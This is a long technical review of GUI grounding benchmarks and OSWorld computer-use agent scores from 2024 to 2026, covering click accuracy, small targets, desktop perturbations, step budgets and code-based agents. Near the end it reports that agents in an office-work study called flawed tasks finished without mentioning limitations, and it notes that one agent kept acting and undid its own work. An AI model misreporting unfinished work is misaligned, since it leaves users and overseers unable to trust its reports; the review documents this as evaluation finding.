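Errors in text selection are measured in words as well as pixels. If a selection starts two words late and ends four words late, its average error is three words. To count as exact, a selection must also have its start and end points close enough to the right places between characters. An exception applies at the beginning and end of a line, where the operating system normally extends the selection to the nearest valid position if the pointer goes too far.

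Placing the text cursor takes a single click, but the target may be only a few pixels wide. In one OSWorld-G instruction, the target is the gap between the word "person" and the number "1". A box can mark that gap, but a click anywhere else on the word would misplace the cursor.

Spreadsheet cells are larger, but empty ones look identical. To find D20, a model has to follow column D down and row 20 across. Selecting A1 to D20 by mouse requires a drag between those two cells, although any point well inside each will do. An agent can often avoid the drag by typing the range into the box that shows the current cell's address.

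With a slider, the correct point depends on the value the user wants. If the track starts at $x_0$, is $L$ pixels long and runs from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, the handle for value $v$ belongs at

$$x = x_0 + L \times \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

On a 200-pixel slider that runs from 0 to 100, each unit takes up 2 pixels. If the harness shrinks the screenshot by a factor of three, each unit is two thirds of a pixel wide in the model's image, so even an accurate model may need to drag the handle roughly into place, check the displayed value, and finish with the arrow keys. If the target box covers the whole slider, a click at 20 counts as correct even when the user asked for 70.

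## Tests of grounding on still screenshots

Most tests of grounding give the model one screenshot and one instruction, such as "Click on Ellipse icon", and the model answers with a single point. The answer counts as correct if the point falls inside a box that an annotator drew around the target. The harness doesn't carry out the click, so the screen never changes.

Cheng and colleagues call the share of correct answers click accuracy. In the notation of *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025), it is

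$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of instructions, $(x_i, y_i)$ the model's point and $B_i$ the target's box. The term after the sum is 1 if the point is inside the box and 0 if it isn't. Some models answer with a box of their own, in which case testers usually take its centre.

Click accuracy, like the training reward, scores a near miss the same as a distant one. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, therefore also report a looser score that accepts any point within two target diagonals of the box's centre, or about 68 pixels for an icon 24 pixels square. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) measures how much a predicted box overlaps the correct one. As its model received more training data, this overlap improved more steadily than click accuracy, which doesn't change when a click moves closer to its target without reaching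 it.

### The main tests and their scores

Later tests followed the design of ScreenSpot, which Cheng and colleagues published with their SeeClick model in 2024. *Iris* (2024) counts 610 screenshots and 1,272 instructions in ScreenSpot: 502 for phones, 334 for desktops and 436 for websites. None of the desktops runs Linux. *OS-ATLAS* found errors in about 11.3% of the annotations and introduced a corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2.

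Two later tests are closer to desktop work. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) collected high-resolution screenshots of professional software. Xie, Deng and colleagues built OSWorld-G from screenshots taken while earlier models attempted OSWorld's tasks.

| Test | Instructions | Screens | Early high score | High score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 1,272 | Phones, Windows, macOS, websites | 53.4% (SeeClick) | 92.1% (Seg2Click-9B) |
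| ScreenSpot-V2 | 1,272 | The same, with corrected labels | 85.1% (OS-Atlas-7B) | 97.5% (Qwen-UI-Agent) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 23 applications, plus Windows, macOS and Linux themselves | 18.9% (OS-Atlas-7B) | 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop | 62.9% (Seed1.5-VL) | 77.8% (SPARK) |

Scores on ScreenSpot-V2 are close to the maximum. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 97.5%, and the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) had already reported 96.5%. That one-point gap is about 13 instructions, too few to show which model locates targets more accurately. Harder tests separate models that score similarly on easy screens. In *GlassGround* (2026), ten open models scored within 4.3 points of each other on clean images, but the range grew to 16.3 points on the same tasks viewed through wearable cameras. *GroundGUI* (2026) reports that its training raised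 one model by 3.5 points on ScreenSpot-V2 and by 14 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Developers now use ScreenSpot-Pro to compare their strongest models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 92.7% for the new model, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude figure comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. When Li and colleagues released the test in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.8%.

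These frontier scores are for models without tools, such as one for zooming in on part of the image. Zooming used to raise scores a lot. Li and colleagues more than doubled OS-Atlas-7B's score, to 40.2%, by cropping the area around its first guess and asking again. For Qwen-UI-Agent, zooming adds only about five points, from 76.6% to 81.5%. *MHVF* (2026), which collects published results, lists GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping at 87.9%, so a weaker model that zooms well can still match a stronger one that doesn't zoom.

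The official ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard was last updated in September 2025, and newer scores come mainly from developers' own reports. These reports differ in image size, zooming and sometimes the number of test items. *GUI-Libra*, for example, counts 1,555 instructions in ScreenSpot-Pro instead of 1,581. Test answers can also end up in training data. *OS-ATLAS* had to remove ScreenSpot items from Wave-UI, a public collection of training examples, before using it.

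### Small targets and icons

The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, those areas would be squares 38 and 204 pixels wide. ScreenSpot's percentage is higher partly because many of its screenshots show only part of the screen.

For ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience of each program to capture screenshots during their normal work. Li's team favoured screens larger than 1920 × 1080, turned off display scaling and included both monitors where someone used two. Xie, Deng and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary use. Many people with a high-resolution monitor also use scaling to make the buttons bigger, so a model will probably do better on their screens than on ScreenSpot-Pro.

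Even on the easy screens of ScreenSpot-V2, all four models that Li and colleagues tested became less accurate as the targets got smaller.

Icons are harder to locate than text, and their small size explains only part of the difference. On ScreenSpot-Pro, OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of text targets but only 4.0% of icons. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o guide a search through enlarged parts of the screenshot, which raised the scores to 64.1% for text and 22.4% for icons. The model still missed more than three quarters of the icons, probably because it hadn't learned what many of them meant. The toolbar icons in a statistics program, for example, are designed for trained users and seldom appear on the web pages that supply most training data.

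The gap between text and icons has nearly closed for everyday software. SeeClick correctly located 72.2% of ScreenSpot's desktop text and 30.0% of its desktop icons. Wang and Huang report 95.2% on desktop icons in ScreenSpot-V2, and 97.8% on text with a smaller version of their model. Icons in professional software remain difficult for open models. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports an average of 66.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro with its 4-billion-parameter model, but still describes icons in engineering, programming and operating-system screens as the hardest cases.

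The language of the instruction matters too. Li and colleagues also supply a Chinese version of every instruction, and when they used these with the same screenshots, UGround's accuracy fell from about 16% to 7.7%.

### Layout, fine manipulation and missing targets

OSWorld-G is the most useful of these tests for finding out why an OSWorld agent misclicks. It uses the same applications at ordinary resolutions, and Xie, Deng and colleagues labelled each item with the skills it requires, so an item can count towards more than one skill. They spent about half an hour on each item, or roughly 280 hours in all.

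| Skill | Seed1.5-VL | UI-TARS-72B | Jedi-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 73.9% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 59.8% | 51.3% |
| Element recognition | 66.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% | 45.5% | 42.4% |
| Layout | 69.6% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 49.0% | 46.6% |
| Fine manipulation | 47.0% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Refusal | 18.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 62.9% | 57.1% | 54.1% | 45.2% | 40.6% |

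These results are from May 2025. By July, the best model in *GTA1* had reached 72.2% overall, and *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports 77.8% with SPARK, a method that inspects likely parts of the screen before it clicks. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives no OSWorld-G score.

Fine manipulation, such as placing a text cursor between two characters or setting a slider, was by far the hardest kind of clicking task. In layout tasks, the model must pick one of several similar elements in different parts of the screen, such as the close button on the top notification bar when other bars also have one. All five models did slightly better on layout tasks than on recognising elements.

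Grounding accuracy depends on how much the instruction relies on position. UI-Vision, a test on desktop software, has a separate set of instructions that identify a target by its place relative to other elements. Xie, Deng and colleagues found that UI-TARS-72B got 14.7% of these right, compared with 31.4% of the basic ones. Qwen-UI-Agent has since reached 70.0% on UI-Vision overall.

Jahin and Parvez tested spatial language with 994 instructions in matched pairs. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same screenshot and the same reference element, but one might ask for the button on its left and the other for the button on its right. None of the 19 models got more than 32% right. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of answers landed on neither target, so most errors did not come from mistaking one target for the other. When an answer did land on one of the two, it was the correct one 82%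 to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, distance and list order. For inside and outside, or visible and hidden, the models did no better than chance.

Marking the two candidates on the screenshot raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%, which again suggests that finding the candidates was the main difficulty. But Jahin and Parvez shrank large screenshots before sending them to commercial models, so the smaller images may have caused some of the misses.

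Some apparent grounding errors occur because the model doesn't know the software. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote every OSWorld-G instruction so that someone who had never used the software could follow it. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became a request to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Most models did better with the rewritten instructions. MAI-UI scores 70.9% on the original version and 75.0% on the rewritten one, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

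Fifty-four of the OSWorld-G instructions refer to something that isn't on the screen, such as a missing Firefox icon, and the model has to refuse them. A model that never refuses can't score more than 90.4% overall. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) adds a separate check before the click, which refused 37 of the 54 impossible instructions and about 17 of the 510 possible ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often targets are missing. If they were missing in 1% of instructions, 1,000 instructions would produce about 7 correct refusals and 33 wrong ones. Even so, a wrong refusal may be less harmful than a wrong click, because the planner can describe the target again. ScreenSpot-Pro has no instructions with missing targets, so GPT-6 Astra's 92.7% doesn't measure how it would handle them.

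### When the box is wrong

Each item has a single box, so a test can mark a useful click outside it as wrong, as the training reward can. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions among the common faults of existing tests and cites an estimate that about 23% of the samples in grounding datasets have labeling problems.

Such faults don't account for most misses. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate from *ConClick*, which used an AI model as the judge, that at most 6% of clicks on a wrong element would have worked as well as a click on the right one. When people judged the supposedly wrong clicks in ScreenSpot-V2, they found a much larger share of valid alternatives on websites, according to Yuan and colleagues.

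Bad labels matter more as scores rise. A few dozen faulty boxes could account for only a small share of the errors of a model with 50% accuracy, but a model at 97.5% has only about 32 errors left on ScreenSpot-V2, and faulty boxes could account for all of them. Further gains may then come from learning the annotators' habits.

### What a still image leaves out

Despite these faults, still screenshots are a good way to measure pointing, because they need no virtual machine and every model sees the same images. At the 0.32 seconds per target that Tian and colleagues measured for their small model, all of ScreenSpot-Pro would take less than nine minutes. The official leaderboard also uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeated runs should give nearly the same answers. A developer can therefore find out within a few hours whether a change, such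 as a different image size, helped.

However, the instruction already names the target, so these tests leave out the decision about what to click. *GUI-360°* (2025) includes more of that decision by giving models a task description and a screenshot from Word, Excel or PowerPoint, then asking them to predict where the next action should take place. GPT-5 and o3 scored between 20% and 30%, while models trained on the benchmark's own data scored above 82%. A low score is harder to interpret on this test because the model may have aimed badly, chosen the wrong step, or chosen a valid step that differed from the recorded one.

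A still image also can't test whether a model can time its actions or find a target that is out of view. On a real desktop, the target may be below the edge of the window, inside a closed menu or on a page that hasn't loaded. *IGG* (2026) tests such cases in small interactive environments, where a model has to scroll, hover, wait or drag before the target appears. Qwen3-VL succeeded on 40.0% of the validation tasks before training and 59.2% after. The same model family does far better on ordinary screenshots, scoring over 94% on ScreenSpot-V2 when combined with SPARK.

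### From one click to a whole task

Suppose a task needs $n$ clicks, each click succeeds with probability $p$, and misses are independent. If a single miss ruins the task, the chance of completing it is $p^n$. At 95% accuracy per click, the chance of completing a ten-click task is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At 99%, the chance of completing a 300-click task is only about 5%. An agent would need 99.77% accuracy per click to complete the 300-click task half the time.

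On a live machine, a miss rarely ruins the task, because the agent can notice it in the next screenshot and click again. If it repairs a share $r$ of its misses, the chance of completing the task becomes

$$\big[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big]^n$$

| Share of misses repaired | 10 clicks at 95% | 300 clicks at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Half | 78% | 22% |
| 90% | 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 97% |

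Repairs can be cheap. If every miss costs just one extra click, 300 successful clicks at 99% accuracy take about 303 attempts.

Recovery from missed clicks can also make the agent that scores lower on still screenshots more successful on full tasks. If one agent hits 95% of its targets and recovers from 90% of its misses, and another hits 98% but recovers from only half of its misses, a test on still screenshots would rank the second higher. On a task with 50 clicks, however, the first would succeed 78% of the time and the second 61%.

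The formula is still too simple, because misses aren't independent. A model that mistakes one icon for another will probably do so again when it sees the same screen, and retrying won't help unless it finds a menu entry or keyboard shortcut instead. Some misses, such as an accidental click on "Send", can't be undone. An agent may also do better than the formula predicts, because it chooses many of its own targets. If it types commands or prefers large buttons, it may never need the tiny icons that lower its ScreenSpot-Pro score.

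Grounding accuracy and task success tend to rise together. Cheng and colleagues compared several saved versions of SeeClick and found that those with higher ScreenSpot scores also did better on three sets of agent tasks. But these were all versions of one model, and further training may have improved other skills too. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) compared different models and found that task success rose roughly in line with grounding accuracy. It concluded that grounding was the main bottleneck, which was reasonable in July 2025, when many general models could barely locate a button. The relationship is probably weaker among models that rarely miss their target. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.8 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, but by only 6.9 points on the version of OSWorld 2.0 that OpenAI reports.

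In Xie, Deng and colleagues' results, UI-TARS-72B located targets on screenshots more accurately than Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, but completed fewer tasks. It scored 90.3% to Operator's 70.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, 38.1% to 36.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 57.1% to 40.6% on OSWorld-G. On OSWorld itself, with 50 steps per task, Operator completed 32.6% of the tasks and UI-TARS-72B 22.7%. Phone screens lowered Operator's ScreenSpot-V2 average, because it hit fewer than half of the targets on them, but they can't explain its lower score on OSWorld-G, whose screenshots come from OSWorld. Operator probably completed more tasks because it was better at deciding what to do next or at noticing when a click had gone wrong.

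## Experiments that change one thing on a running desktop

To measure how many more tasks an agent would complete if it clicked more accurately, researchers keep the tasks and most of the agent the same, change one part, and run the tasks again. Comparing the scores of Operator and UI-TARS-72B can't isolate this effect, because the two differ in training, size and much else.

Xie and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on OSWorld in 2024. Their agents failed about 90% of the tasks or more, so we can infer little about current models from these results alone. Later researchers have tried similar changes with better models.

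### Four kinds of input

The 2024 agents received an accessibility tree, a screenshot, both, or a Set-of-Mark screenshot with numbered boxes. Xie and colleagues used the text versions of GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro for agents that received only the tree.

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 12.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
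| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini-Pro Vision | 2.4% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised the number of tasks GPT-4V completed from about 19 to about 45. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tree probably helped because it gives each element's position. GPT-4o did no better with both inputs than with the tree alone, which suggests that it got almost nothing useful from the screenshot.

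The accessibility tree didn't help every model, and Gemini-Pro Vision did worse with it. Set-of-Mark was even less consistent. Xie and colleagues suspect that a desktop has too many elements for Set-of-Mark, since every cell of a spreadsheet can get its own box. Their Set-of-Mark test also changed two things at once, because the harness sent a text list of the elements along with the marked screenshot.

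### Resolution and history

For the next two experiments, Xie and colleagues used only 10% of the tasks, or about 37. Each task therefore accounts for 2.7 percentage points of the success rate, and an agent with a 5% success rate completes about two tasks.

OSWorld tested GPT-4V on screenshots shrunk to between 20% and 80% of their original width and height. With plain screenshots, GPT-4V did better at higher resolutions. However, it had to give coordinates for the full 1920 × 1080 screen, so it also had to convert positions in the smaller images to full-size coordinates. Harnesses now usually do this conversion. With Set-of-Mark, which needs no coordinates, the score rose when the image shrank to 768 × 432 and dropped only at the smallest size. This is consistent with the conversion causing some of the errors on smaller plain screenshots, but with 37 tasks it could also be chance.

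In the history experiment, the agent received one, two or three earlier turns, or as many as would fit. More history helped with Set-of-Mark, where each turn included text, but not with screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues concluded that models of the time were poor at using a series of images.

Small experiments like these need repeated runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent may complete an OSWorld task once and fail it the next time, even though nothing has changed. They ran each task several times and used paired tests, which compare results on the same task under two settings.

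### Moved, shrunk and cluttered windows

Xie and colleagues also changed the starting windows in 28 tasks on which agents had been doing well, with a success rate of 50.8%. They moved the window, shrank it to its minimum size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. The success rate fell by 60% to 80%, to roughly three to six completed tasks out of 28. The agents could sometimes switch to the right window, but they didn't maximise it.

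Part of this drop may come from how the team chose the tasks. If an agent's results vary from run to run, it will tend to do worse the second time on tasks it happened to do well on, with or without a disturbance. The drop is probably too large for task selection to explain all of it.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, avoided the selection problem by disturbing all 369 OSWorld tasks. They tried nine changes, four of which appear here:

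| Model | Undisturbed | Extra program open | Windows minimised | Screenshot resized | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 19.3% | 20.8% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

The two UI-TARS models, which ByteDance trained for computer use, succeeded 14% to 32% less often when another program was open or their windows disappeared. The success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, fell by about two thirds, similar to GPT-4V's drop in 2024. The agents had at most 15 steps, so even one that could restore a window had few steps to spare for it.

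The other two columns are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues resized the image that the agent received without changing the desktop, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B then clicked in the wrong places. Some of those misses may have occurred because the model gave coordinates on the wrong scale, which a harness can correct. They also drew the pop-up onto the image, so an agent that clicked its "OK" button would hit whatever was on the desktop at that spot, and the pop-up wouldn't close as a real one would.

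Other agents have been less affected. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual noise reduced the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of several attempts. The drop was 6.6% for Claude's computer-use agent and 10.1% and 12.5% for two other agents that click by coordinates. Counting a task as completed after a single success can hide a drop in reliability.

The best general model that Sun and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed only 11% of the undisturbed tasks, so it remains unclear whether a leading model from late 2026 would still have trouble with a minimised window. Harnesses can also prevent some of these errors. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks for changes on the desktop. Before each click, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the last screenshot. If a dialog box has opened since then, the harness blocks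 the click and sends the model a new screenshot.

### More steps

In XLANG Lab's July 2025 re-evaluation, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% on the same tasks, depending on its step budget. Because the budget can more than double an OSWorld score, a score quoted without it is incomplete.

Most other agents gained less. The figures below come from Xie, Deng and colleagues and Savarese and colleagues, who tested on the original OSWorld:

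| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 19.7% | 32.6% | not given |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.7% | 24.6% | not given |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 22.7% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| o3 with GTA1-7B | not given | 43.4% | 45.2% |

Xie, Deng and colleagues ran the GPT-4o agent four times at each step budget. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 steps added 2.0 points, but the standard deviation between runs at 100 steps was 1.8 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

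An agent can use extra steps to finish a long task or to recover from a mistake. In *Agent S2* (2025), the agent failed 29 OSWorld tasks with 15 steps but completed them with 50, which the paper attributes to self-correction and trying other approaches. In one run, the agent tried to select a paragraph by its appearance, noticed that this had failed, and switched to a tool that finds text by its words. Some of the 29 tasks may have gone better by chance on the second try. Subtracting the number of tasks that the agent completed with 15 steps but failed with 50 from the 29 would allow for this.

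Choosing better actions can reduce the number of steps an agent needs. Savarese and colleagues had UI-TARS-1.5-7B propose 32 actions at each step and used a judge model to pick one. This agent did better with 15 steps than the ordinary version did with 100. It also finished sooner, because the proposals can run in parallel. This suggests that the ordinary agent used many of its 100 steps on bad actions and their consequences.

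More steps can also do harm, as PC Agent-E showed on Windows when it carried on after finishing and undid its own work.

### The same planner with a different grounding model

The most direct test of how much grounding limits an agent is to keep its planner and replace only the model that finds where to click. Xie, Deng and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in 2025, deliberately keeping the rest of the agent simple. GPT-4o scored 5.0% on OSWorld by itself, 17.0% with Aguvis-72B choosing where to click and 22.7% with Jedi-7B, all with 15 steps or fewer. The 5.0% matches GPT-4o's 2024 result, however, so the prompts may have changed along with the grounding model. The 5.7-point gain from Aguvis to Jedi is the cleaner comparison.

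A large model isn't necessarily the best choice for grounding. *Agent S2* tested several grounding models in the same framework, and the agent completed more tasks with either of two 7-billion-parameter models than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small improvements in grounding may have little effect on task completion. Jedi-7B beat Jedi-3B by 3.2 points on the still screenshots of OSWorld-G, but by only 0.3 points on OSWorld's tasks.

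With stronger planners, grounding matters less. Savarese and colleagues tested two planners with two sizes of their grounding model on OSWorld-Verified:

| Planner | GTA1-7B | GTA1-32B | Gain from better grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.1% | 55.4% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | 63.4% | 2.4 points |
| Gain from the better planner | 7.9 points | 8.0 points | |

The larger grounding model scores 13.5 points higher than the smaller one on ScreenSpot-Pro but adds only about two points on OSWorld. Most ScreenSpot-Pro screens are harder than anything in OSWorld, where an agent that misses its target can usually try again. GPT-5 also replaced o3 as the judge that picks among proposed actions, so the eight-point difference isn't due to planning alone.

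The same four combinations produced different results on Windows Agent Arena. GPT-5 scored 1.3 points higher than o3 with the smaller grounding model and 0.6 lower with the larger one. Switching to the larger grounding model added 3.3 points for o3 and 1.4 for GPT-5. With 154 tasks, each task is worth 0.65 points, so none of these gaps is very informative. Still, they are a reason not to treat the eight-point advantage as a general rule about planning and grounding.

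### Clicking or writing code

An agent that can edit a spreadsheet with a short program doesn't have to find the cells on the screen. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an agent where one model, the orchestrator, divides up the task and gives each part either to a programmer, which writes Python or shell scripts, or to an operator, which clicks. The agent scored 60.8% on OSWorld, ahead of two agents that mainly clicked, Agent S2.5 with 56.0% and GTA1 with 53.1%. It took 10.2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for GTA1.

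CoAct-1 differed from the other two agents in more than its use of code. It used o3 as the orchestrator, o4-mini as the programmer and a model that OpenAI had trained for computer use as the operator, while the other two paired o3 with grounding models. Its limits allowed up to 375 steps, though every run ended within 150. In Song and colleagues' scores by application, CoAct-1 did especially well in spreadsheets (70.2%) and VS Code (78.3%). This is consistent with a benefit from code, but it doesn't show how much of the lead over GTA1 code explains.

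Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing each model with two interfaces, their own and the existing open-source CUA Driver, while keeping the harness and programming tools the same. Across four models on OSWorld, their interface scored 6.5 points higher on average, with 17% fewer steps and 30% lower cost. Both interfaces let the model use code, the accessibility tree and the mouse, so the gain comes from how the tools work rather than from which tools are available. Their interface can carry out several actions in one call, wait for a dialog box to open, and report what changed without another screenshot.

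A written guide to the tools cut the share of calls that the interface rejected for badly formed arguments from 17.4% to 1.4%. Without the guide, an agent could look worse at using a computer than it is because it gets the call format wrong.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, moved furthest from the screen. Their main agent can't click at all. It reads and changes files and application data through code, and calls a separate GUI agent when it needs the mouse. In one experiment they kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the main agent and replaced the GUI agent, normally also Opus, with SFR-CUA, their own model with 31 billion parameters. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks:

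| System | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| SFR-CUA alone | 66.9% | 7.6% |
| StateAct, Opus as GUI agent | 81.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct, SFR-CUA as GUI agent | 81.1% | 43.2% |

SFR-CUA's rise from 66.9% to 81.1% is poor evidence of a large gain from using code, because the second score comes mostly from Opus, which scores 80.9% by itself. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. Using a much weaker GUI agent lowered the score by less than one point on OSWorld-Verified, but by 18.4 points on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

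That second drop is surprisingly large. With Opus as the GUI agent, the system used it on only 28 of the 108 tasks. If replacing Opus with SFR-CUA had affected only those 28, their scores would have had to fall by about 71 points on average. The main agent may have called SFR-CUA on more tasks or spent many steps repairing its work, and some of the gap may be chance. Yang and colleagues reasonably attribute the drop to harder visual work in the longer tasks, but it probably overstates how much the score depends on clicking alone.

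Besides changing how the agent acts, StateAct summarises old history, keeps a written plan, and has a separate checker inspect the saved result before the agent may stop. Removing the checker lowered the OSWorld 2.0 score from 61.6% to 57.5%, and removing the plan and summaries lowered it to 58.7%. The biggest drop, to 51.3%, came from removing the GUI agent and giving the main agent the mouse. With both code and clicks, the main agent did worse than Opus working from screenshots. Wang and colleagues got their best results by giving one agent everything, but they used newer models and different tools, so the two findings don't settle whether a separate agent should do the clicking.

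Code alone wasn't enough either. With only a command line, Opus scored 45.9%, though that version also lacked the checker and the helper agents.

Yang and colleagues reviewed the 79 tasks that StateAct hadn't fully completed and attributed 38 to wrong values or misread instructions. They conclude that the main limit is now the agent's reasoning rather than its perception. That is true of StateAct, but it was designed to look at the screen as little as possible, so it had few chances to misread it.

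### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that leading models can now click well enough. The company gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked only through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, with no accessibility tree or access to the files. A program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each earned 98% of the points.

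Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. They may still have missed some targets and tried again, but these misses no longer changed the final result.

Most of the remaining losses came from misread values, which caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points across the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined. Two tasks that required the agent to follow a drawn line accounted for all the points Opus lost and over 80% of those Terra lost. Misreading is a problem of vision rather than grounding, because an agent that reads a 6 as an 8 can click on the right cell and still type the wrong number.

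These errors are also hard to catch. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the task as done without mentioning any limitation. Retrying often doesn't help, because models tend to misread the same item each time. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items they got wrong in every attempt.

Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same files and instructions with code tools in place of the browser. The top models scored two to three points higher with code, but its main advantage on these tasks is now its lower cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one by Opus $0.94 instead of $2.90. The comparison slightly favours the browser because the company left in a few instructions that named actions such as Cut (Ctrl+X), which make little sense in code.

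Browser office work is much narrower than a full desktop. The 52 tasks cover three programs from one company, with similar menus and many examples online. OSWorld adds image editing, video players, system settings and work across separate windows, and ScreenSpot-Pro includes engineering programs with much less familiar icons. Nobody has yet published a similar point-by-point audit for these. Until then, the Excel result is good reason to expect that clicking is no longer the main obstacle in familiar software, but weaker reason to expect the same for the rest of the desktop.

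## Whole-task scores on OSWorld, 2024 to 2026

When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of its tasks. In August 2026, the top official score was 90.2%. Most of that rise must come from better models, but the test conditions changed too. XLANG Lab corrected the tasks, the usual step limit rose from 15 to 100, and some agents could now write code or attempt each task ten times.

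### The record

OSWorld's maintainers keep official results in a workbook, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces as it stood on 7 August 2026. The table combines entries from that workbook with scores that developers published themselves. Every score from July 2025 onwards is on OSWorld-Verified.

| Date | Agent | Score | Step budget | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
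| April 2024 | GPT-4 with an accessibility tree | 12.24% | 15 | Original tasks |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 32.6% | 50 | Original tasks |
| July 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.76% | 150 | Code |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 100 | Code, ten attempts per task |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 | Code, ten attempts per task |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 100 | Two runs |
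| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 100 | Developer's own test, five runs |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0% | 100 | Developer's own test, five runs |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | Code, one run |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | One run |

Claude Fable 5 has the highest official score for a model working by itself, without code or an accessibility tree. Intelligence Indeed's entry is an agentic framework, and the workbook doesn't list the model it uses, so readers can't tell how much the framework adds to the score.

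Steel.dev keeps a separate list, mostly of developers' own figures, which it last checked in October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max leads it with 86.1%. The list omits Intelligence Indeed, so the two leaderboards have different leaders. It also ranks Operator's score on the original tasks alongside scores on the corrected ones. Some newer results, such as the 72.6% OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, are from OSWorld 2.0 and belong to a different series.

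### What the human baseline measures

The computer science students Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72.36%. The students were new to the software, so this baseline is a fair estimate of what a capable newcomer can do. People who use the software every week would probably fail fewer tasks, but Xie and colleagues didn't test them.

The comparison is also lopsided because the models were trained on manuals and forum posts about all of these programs, and many OSWorld tasks come from such sources. A model's training data may therefore include the solution to a task that a student had to work out by opening menus.

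The 72.36% also comes from the 2024 version of the tasks, but XLANG Lab still used it for comparison after the 2025 corrections. Many of those corrections made the scoring scripts accept more valid answers, so the same students would probably score higher on OSWorld-Verified.

It is hard to say when agents first passed the baseline. Steel.dev lists the 76.26% that the AGI Company reported for its OSAgent in October 2025, after training it on OSWorld's virtual machines. Agent S3 became the first official entry above the baseline that December, scoring 72.6% with ten attempts per task. HIPPO Agent, which can use code, scored 74.5% with one attempt per task in February 2026. Two models that did not use code, Holo3 and Kimi K2.6, passed the baseline on 20 April.

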